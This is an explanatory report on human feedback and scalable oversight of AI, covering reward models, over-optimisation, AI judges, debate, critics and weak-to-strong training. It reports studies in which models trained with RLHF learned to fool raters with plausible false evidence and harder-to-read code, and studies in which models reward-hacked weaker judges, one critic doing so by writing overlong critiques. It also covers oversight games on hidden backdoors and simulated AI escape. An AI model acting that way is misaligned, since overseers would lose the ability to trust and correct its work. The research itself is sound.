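The reward model in RLHF has to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a score for any answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

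P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two. The same curve described the traveller whose errors became rarer as the stakes rose.

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The best-fitting scores put A one point above B and B one point above C, so the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared those two. Scoring new answers that resemble the ones people compared saves even more judgements. The reward model can do this because it is a neural network that takes the answer itself as input.

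Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games by having contractors watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. On the robot tasks, 700 choices worked nearly as well as training on the true score. On the Atari games, 5,500 choices gave mixed results, and on one game the agent never got past the first level. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no scoring formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

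The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in wages and the computing cost $25, and concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little. That was true of short clips that anyone could judge, but Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers managed 25 sentences an hour, and at that rate 5,500 judgements would take 220 hours.

### Choosing what to ask, and when

Developers can also make each judgement more informative by letting the learning system choose which examples people label, a method called *active learning*. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random selection from the same comparisons. The program considered about ten pairs of clips for every pair it showed to a person, and it chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

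Disagreement between models is different from ordinary uncertainty, even when the average prediction is the same. If the three models put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, the person's answer can help correct at least two of them. If all three put it at 50%, the clips may be equally good, and then the answer is little better than a coin toss.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which their three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose by the value of information. For example, the models may disagree strongly about two clips of behaviour that the agent will never show again. A person's answer would then improve the reward model without changing what the agent does.

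When people give their answers also matters. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned from a beginner's play, so its scores were unreliable for the better play that came later. The researchers therefore spread the questions throughout training and asked fewer as it went on. Old judgements become less useful as the system changes, much as the routing rules did when raters gained practice.

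### Written rules instead of ratings

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human ratings of harmfulness. They started with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful and gave it requests that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers. The model answered each request, then repeatedly criticised and rewrote its answer, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of about ten. The researchers trained a second model on the final versions. This second model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers then trained a reward model on these AI choices about harmfulness, mixed with human choices about helpfulness.

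Ordinary RLHF at the time used tens of thousands of human choices, too many for anyone to read and work out what they reward overall, but anyone can read ten principles. Principles are also easier to change. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial questions at all. Correcting this with human ratings would mean collecting new ones, but developers who use written principles can change a sentence and have the AI produce the ratings again.

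Crowd workers judged the model trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than the one trained on human ratings of harm. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older model had learned from raters who preferred the more evasive one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than from replacing human raters with AI.

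People also contributed more than the "about ten principles". They wrote the provoking requests and a few worked examples, supplied every rating of helpfulness and judged the result. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should write them in future. A principle that is badly worded, or that the AI misreads, affects thousands of labels at once, whereas a careless rater affects only the labels she gives.

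Later projects also left routine judging to AI models. Jain and colleagues reserved human judgement for uncertain sentences and reference verdicts, and Anthropic's test of research choices used a Claude model as the judge. Neither project shows how its company divides rating work between people and models overall.

### Training too hard on a learned score

A reward model only predicts how people would judge an answer, and training searches for answers with high predicted scores. The longer the search, the more likely it is to find answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

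*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human ratings would have been too expensive. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised answers for a small model's score and tracked the gold score.

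The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the answers from what the original model would have written, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

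gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d),

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain. For reinforcement learning the curve is d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
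|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Choosing among six answers brings nearly two thirds of the possible gain. Going from 1,400 to 22,000 answers takes almost 16 times as much computing and makes the result slightly worse, but a developer who looked only at the small reward model's score would see continuous improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, so it also fits data they hadn't seen when they chose it.

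Random error in the reward model explains part of the effect. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average, because the other point comes from error. But under these assumptions, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, so quality would never fall. Since it did fall, the errors must either follow a different distribution or be larger for the kinds of answer that optimisation favours. For example, reward models are known to score long answers too highly, which could cause such a fall. This does little harm among answers of ordinary length, but a long search for high scores will find padded ones.

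Reward models improve with new human judgements but not with repeated training on old ones. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons brought higher true quality and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons worked much better than training four times on the same ones, which made no difference. Penalising the model being optimised for moving too far from its starting point, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping earlier.

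Newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with these methods and follows the same curve as in reinforcement learning. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

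Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Because the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, new comparisons are wasted if training is too timid to use them, and harder training is wasted (or harmful) if there are too few comparisons.

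Because of the logarithm, the first judgements raise the limit far more than later ones. If p is 1, so that every judgement is useful for every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. If p is 0.01, the same increase raises it by 84%. So the less useful a judgement about one request is for others, the longer it is worth collecting more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest model they trained, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable quality, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M did almost as well (99.0%), so the data support steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

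The theory assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. Active learning, which uses earlier answers to choose later comparisons, might do better, and Aouad and colleagues name it as a next step, along with tests on human preferences. Both they and Gao and colleagues treat their "gold" models as right by definition, so neither group measured the gap between a rater's choice and what would have been best for her.

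### AI judges that share the mistakes of the models they judge

Averaging several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, according to earlier work that Aouad and colleagues cite, but it can't correct a mistake that all the models make. The same problem arises when one language model rates another, as in AI feedback and much of today's testing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. This is an older measure, which the researchers refined to count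 two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take into account the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

Nine AI judges then marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without access to the correct answers. A multiple-choice version of the same questions showed how accurate each model was and how similar it was to the judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Keeping a model from judging its own answers therefore isn't enough to make the marks fair.

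A panel of judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If three judges are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong in 10%, and their agreement makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful as a check on each other just as their remaining errors become harder for people to find. The models date from early 2025 or before, and all the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the trend may differ in newer systems or longer work. The researchers also note that their results are correlations and do not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

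Differences between models also help in training. In 12 pairs of models, a stronger model learned more from a weaker one's labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Similarly, a person could add to an AI's prediction only when the person and the AI made different mistakes. Human judgements can expose errors that a whole panel of AI judges shares, although people are not a perfectly independent check either.

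### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

Many developers use AI judges without such a check. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most testing procedures either treat the AI's verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections, such as asking the AI several times, which leaves any consistent bias in place.

A better correction uses a small random sample that both people and the AI have judged. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. On a random 400 of them it passes 91%, while people pass 85%. The AI is therefore too generous by about six percentage points, and subtracting this gives

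corrected pass rate = 90% + (85% − 91%) = 84%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, which gives valid confidence intervals whatever the quality of the AI's predictions. A poor AI judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

To see how much human work this saves, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose that people and the AI disagree on 10% of the sample. The uncertainty in an estimate is its variance:

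- People alone: 0.85 × 0.15 / 400 = 0.000319
- AI corrected by people: (0.10 − 0.06²) / 400 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 10,000 = 0.000250

The two parts of the second line are the uncertainty about how generous the AI's verdicts are and the uncertainty in the rate at which it passes outputs. To bring the total uncertainty down to 0.000250 without the AI, people would have to judge about 510 outputs. At 25 judgements an hour, that would take about four and a half hours more than the 16 they spent on the sample, so this is the time that the AI's 10,000 verdicts saved.

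| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 10,000 outputs | 90% | ±0.6 points |
| People alone, 400 outputs | 85% | ±3.5 points |
| AI corrected by people | 84% | ±3.1 points |

The AI's own estimate looks by far the most precise, but its narrow margin of error accounts only for random sampling error and leaves out the AI's bias. Most of the information comes from the human sample. That sample can also cover many more outputs without growing, because 400 judgements give about the same margin of error for ten million outputs as for 10,000.

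How much the AI adds depends on how often it disagrees with people. If it disagrees too often, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to multiply the AI's verdicts by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight never makes it less precise than using people alone. The table shows what the 400 human judgements would be worth at other rates of disagreement, with the pass rates unchanged. (With these pass rates, the two must disagree on at least 6%.)

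| Disagreement in the sample | Worth with the simple correction | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 850 | 870 |
| 8% | 640 | 670 |
| 10% | 510 | 570 |
| 15% | 340 | 440 |

Collecting more AI verdicts would barely help. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that AI verdicts can multiply the value of human judgements by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. With 10% disagreement, ρ² is about 0.31 in this example, so even if the AI judged a billion outputs, the 400 human judgements could never be worth more than about 580.

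Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the AI judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels. The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a uniformly random sample of items for people to label, and unbiased estimates. The limit does not apply in the worked case, because the judge agrees with people 90% of the time and the model succeeds 85% of the time. With 6% disagreement, the saving is slightly more than twofold. If the model succeeded 92% of the time and the judge still agreed on 90%, the limit would apply, and 400 labels could be worth no more than 800.

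High agreement alone is weak evidence that a judge saves many human judgements. In the example, a judge that passed every output would agree with people on 85% of them and contribute no information. A judge with high agreement can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a model judges several better models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and they are right wherever it is right. They differ from it only where it is wrong, so it marks each of their additional correct answers as an error and gives the best model the lowest score.

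Older models are often used to test new ones, so Dorner and colleagues expect their limit to matter most for the newest systems. In their experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings a little. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, but the limit still applies to a stronger judge unless it is better than the model it tests. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit also applies to people, so if crowd workers judge less accurately than the model performs, even many of their labels can at most double the value of a few expert ones.

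Developers can manage with even fewer human labels if they only want to know whether an update has made a model worse. People then need to judge only the cases where the old and new versions differ, since identical outputs can't change the comparison. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a test on this idea and reduces the number of labels in proportion to how rare the differences are. If the versions differed on 5% of cases, people would need roughly a twentieth as many labels. An AI judge can direct people to the suspicious differences, as long as every difference keeps some minimum chance of selection and cases are selected before anyone sees their labels. Under these conditions, a biased judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the result.

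Without a minimum chance of human review for every output, people would never see the judge's confident mistakes, as with confidence-based routing. Even a random sample is poor at finding rare faults. If one output in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 400 will contain no dangerous outputs about two thirds of the time.

All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct. If people pass a wrong answer because it looks convincing, the corrected estimate will count it as a pass too, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

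## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

When a task is too hard for raters to judge reliably, they accept wrong answers that look convincing. A model in training can then earn more approval either by doing the task better or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept all its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%. If its wrong answers become more convincing, so that raters accept 65% of them, approval rises to 82.5% with no gain in accuracy. If raters still accepted only 40% of its wrong answers, the model would have to be right about 71% of the time to reach the same approval rate.

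### Training that makes errors harder to see

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with real raters. They trained two language models, small even for 2024, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the passages they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated raters, who usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

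People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who rated answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. People approved more of the outputs produced after training, but the share that was correct barely rose.

| | Passages, reward model for this task | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
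|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' overall error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the first model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their tests instead of following the code. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier. Nobody can read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes, so the results for passages partly reflect the volume limit, and the programming results are better evidence about difficulty.

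Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. They found that the published code gave the model only the opening of each passage during training, and in about 87% of cases the opening lacked the information needed to answer. The code gave the reward models none of the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

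Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original result. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and none of the human ratings. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also missing their endings, but they did not retrain the model for those problems.

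*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on a discussion forum, includes a reply by Wen and colleagues. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a rater short of time can't check a long document either.

The human measurements remain valid, since raters did accept more wrong outputs after training, but it is unclear how often a competent developer would produce such a model. The reply also means that the critics' experiment does more than identify a bug. Without the passage, the reward model had to score work it could not reliably assess, and training against it rewarded persuasion, whereas the same kind of training rewarded accuracy when the reward model had the passage.

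Later experiments that did not use that code found similar effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers that received the top rating to more than 80%, and also increased misleading language. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A much weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution and supplied the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model was finding wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is *reward hacking*, the same process as the over-optimisation of learned scores, here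 with a judge weaker than the model being trained.

### Splitting a task into parts people can check

Someone who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. To check a summary of a long book, they could compare each chapter's summary with the chapter, then compare the overall summary with the chapter summaries. In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers first train AI helpers on small tasks that people can rate. People then use the helpers' work to rate work on a larger task, and the model trained on those ratings can help them rate work on an even larger one.

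Splitting up a task helps people judge it if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and good parts add up to a good whole. The first condition may not hold, since Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters misjudged about a quarter of the single sentences they checked. Judging a part takes less time than judging the whole, but it may require just as much knowledge.

Errors also accumulate. If a judgement depends on 20 parts and people have an independent 95% chance of being right about each, they are right about all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). In recursive reward modelling, a mistake at one level can also carry over into the helpers that people rely on at the next.

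Some flaws come from how the parts of a work interact. A harmless clause in a long contract may become dangerous because of a definition hundreds of pages away. Two reviewers who each read only one of these passages would both approve. Someone has to know to read the passages together, and that may require the ability the reviewers lack. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) accordingly describes this approach as one for tasks that are easy to divide.

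### AI critics

A critic is an AI model that looks for flaws in another model's work and describes them to the person judging that work, as in Shah and colleagues' example of the lawyer with the long contract. The method depends on flaws being easier to recognise than to find.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sums up earlier experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code that a model had written. One of the critics was CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that critics also report problems that don't exist.

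To show that the person still contributes, researchers would also have to compare the pair with the critic alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues did for other combinations. The person would mainly contribute by rejecting false alarms. Suppose a critic reports 100 problems, of which 60 are real, and a reviewer rejects 30 of the 40 false ones but also 5 of the real ones. About 85% of the remaining reports are correct, up from 60%, but they include only 55 of the 60 real problems. The pair does better than the critic alone only if removing the 30 false alarms matters more than losing the 5 real problems.

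Critics can find errors that skilled people miss. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that an automatic Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's own engineers had written that code and missed the bugs. However, the estimate doesn't include the time engineers would have spent on false alarms.

A reviewer can reject a false alarm only if she understands the code well enough. When the code is too difficult for her, she cannot reliably tell who is right if a critic reports a subtle flaw and the author denies it. Letting the author reply turns the critique into a short debate.

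### Debate with human judges

In a debate between two AI models, each can win by exposing the other's errors, so the judge only has to decide which side has shown a flaw, not find the flaws alone. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early results, which depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges did better still when the researchers had selected the debaters for persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges had the same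 information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Hiding a text is a convenient but imperfect way to simulate a gap in ability, because a debater can settle a dispute about a text by quoting it, whereas a quotation may not help a judge who can't follow the argument.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on judges who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They assessed factual claims after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser assigned to one side, and were more accurate after debates. When the adviser contradicted a judge's initial view, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges with mainstream beliefs.

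Carro and colleagues ran a larger comparison on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. In one condition, judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In another, judges questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement, which was false half the time. The experiment had 507 human participants across all conditions, and the researchers also tried AI models as judges. The AI results below are for models that were not told what to believe.

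| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Several people, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

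Debate clearly improved people's judgement, but from a low starting point. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates alone and 80 questioned a single adviser. With 92 people, 57.6% is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The trial is stronger evidence that debate moved people away from false beliefs than that one person who has read a debate can be trusted to pick the right answer.

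Combining several people's votes did more to raise accuracy, and it doesn't require them to talk to each other. Discussing the debate afterwards took extra time but left groups about as accurate as before the discussion (63.0% and 62.2%). Confident judges were also more accurate. Among those who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the pooled data. An organisation that has specialists could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to them.

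GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges in the table, was right about 85% of the time before any debate, far more often than people were after one. A person would therefore have done better by asking a good AI model than by reading two models arguing. The balanced choice of judges lowered the human scores, but probably not by enough to reverse this.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) makes that comparison directly. In its two studies, some people could consult the AI model freely and others had help from an oversight procedure. The procedures gave no overall advantage. The paper also notes that debate had beaten a single adviser in earlier trials where the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. It reports no known published test in which any oversight procedure with human judges had beaten free consultation with a leading model.

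Free consultation works because today's models usually answer honestly. Researchers developed debate for models that might not, and such models would also mislead a judge in free consultation. A fair test would therefore compare the two methods using an adviser that is sometimes dishonest in ways the judge can't predict. An adviser that is wrong half the time is less reliable than current models, and an always honest one wouldn't show how either method handles the models that worry researchers most.

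### Debate as a way to train

Debate can also supply rewards during training, where it is meant to stop a model from exploiting the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, one version of the training added a critic. A model wrote a solution, the same model in a second role argued that the solution was wrong, and the weaker judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of eight independent verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six verdicts favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

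Without the critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on. Adding the critic delayed this decline considerably. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on AI feedback and training on correct answers.

The two-percentage-point gain is small, and the stability matters more. Developers need known answers to tell when accuracy is highest and stop training there. On tasks without them, a method whose accuracy doesn't decline after its peak is much safer to use. The method also prevented the decline with a weaker judge if the solver could answer the critic in an extra round.

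In early runs without a length limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think such hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players. A short word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and that explanation is what a judge beyond the difficulty limit would most need.

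The experiment was possible because answers in mathematics are easy to check. It is still an open question whether the same balance would hold in a dispute about a research plan, where the judge can't reduce the question to a final number.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Developers can accept poor judgements instead of helping people judge better, and try to train a model that is better than its labels. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model learns from examples labelled by a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in 2023, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

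The strong model can surpass its supervisor because it may already have the relevant knowledge, which the labels only need to bring out. If the labels are wrong at random, the model can learn the pattern that most of them follow and ignore the exceptions. But if the supervisor always mistakes polished arguments for sound ones, a capable model can learn that pattern just as easily. The method therefore depends on the supervisor's errors being harder to learn than the truth. Reward models tend to score long answers higher, which suggests that people's errors aren't random.

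Researchers measure success by the share of the gap that training closes:

gap closed = (strong model's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a result of 70% closes half the gap.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve such methods. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap. Agents running on Claude, which proposed ideas, tested them and shared findings with each other, closed 97%. In the example above, that would mean scores of 64.6% for the researchers and 79.4% for the agents. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, several times as many as the researchers, and used about $18,000 worth of computing.

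Anthropic notes that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it deploys, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The second limitation is more serious for supervision beyond human ability. The agents could try one idea after another because they could compare the ideas by score, and calculating that score requires knowing how well a model does with correct labels. A task that nobody can judge has no correct labels, so the score cannot be calculated. A method would have to be shown to work on tasks with known answers and then transfer to tasks without them. The difficulty with larger models suggests that a method can fail to transfer even when the answers are known.

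If agents succeeded by inventing a training method that their human supervisors didn't fully understand, people would also have the new task of deciding whether the high score was genuine.

### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no single person can answer a question, but several specialists can each rule out some of the possible answers. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show that such partial judgements are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is.

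The researchers consider multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option falls in one specialist's field. For every question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in her field. If she says yes, they have the correct answer, and if she says no, they can rule out her option. Because they pick the specialist at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

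A correct AI answer is then never ruled out. An incorrect one is one of K − 1 wrong options, so it is ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the system's accuracy and q is how often its answer is ruled out, then q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1) × q.

With four options and 10% of the system's answers ruled out, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. (Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of the share of answers that are not ruled out, which gives the same result.)

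The estimate is right on average, but ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer. To match the precision of n full answers, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, they need 386 ruled-out options for every 100 full answers when there are four options per question, and 2,100 when there are 16. In the four-option case, 400 ruled-out options give a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, twice as wide as with 400 full answers. Combining both kinds of judgement gives a more precise estimate than using either alone.

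In tests on medical abstracts, ruled-out options alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from full answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the estimate from ruled-out options was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers, and was too imprecise to be useful. Ruled-out options also worked as a signal for automatically designing agent systems, which outperformed systems that people had designed by hand.

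Yin and colleagues generated these judgements from known correct answers, so their simulated specialists never made the mistakes that real ones would. Specialists who wrongly say that difficult cases fall outside their field would make an AI system look worse than it is. Suppose that in the four-option example, a specialist whose field contains the answer wrongly rules it out 10% of the time. About 3% of the ruled-out options are then correct answers, and the estimate falls from 70% to about 64%.

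The method also needs a question that divides neatly into fields. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to debug a large service, where each team can say that a fault didn't come from its component. It would help little with a proof or a strategy, where the possible answers don't fall into different people's fields. Still, unlike the other remedies, it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole problem or trust an AI model's explanation of it.

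### As the gap in ability widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how quickly oversight fails as the system pulls ahead of its overseer. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen system wins, and they measure skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating for the game is E₁ and the other side's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

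1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The researchers had AI models play four games against each other and examined how skill in each game rose with general ability, which they measured with ratings from a public chatbot comparison site. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

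| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret saboteur in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge's estimated success rate in debate is almost no better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, which helps explain why debate looks far better than they do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had the highest success rate.

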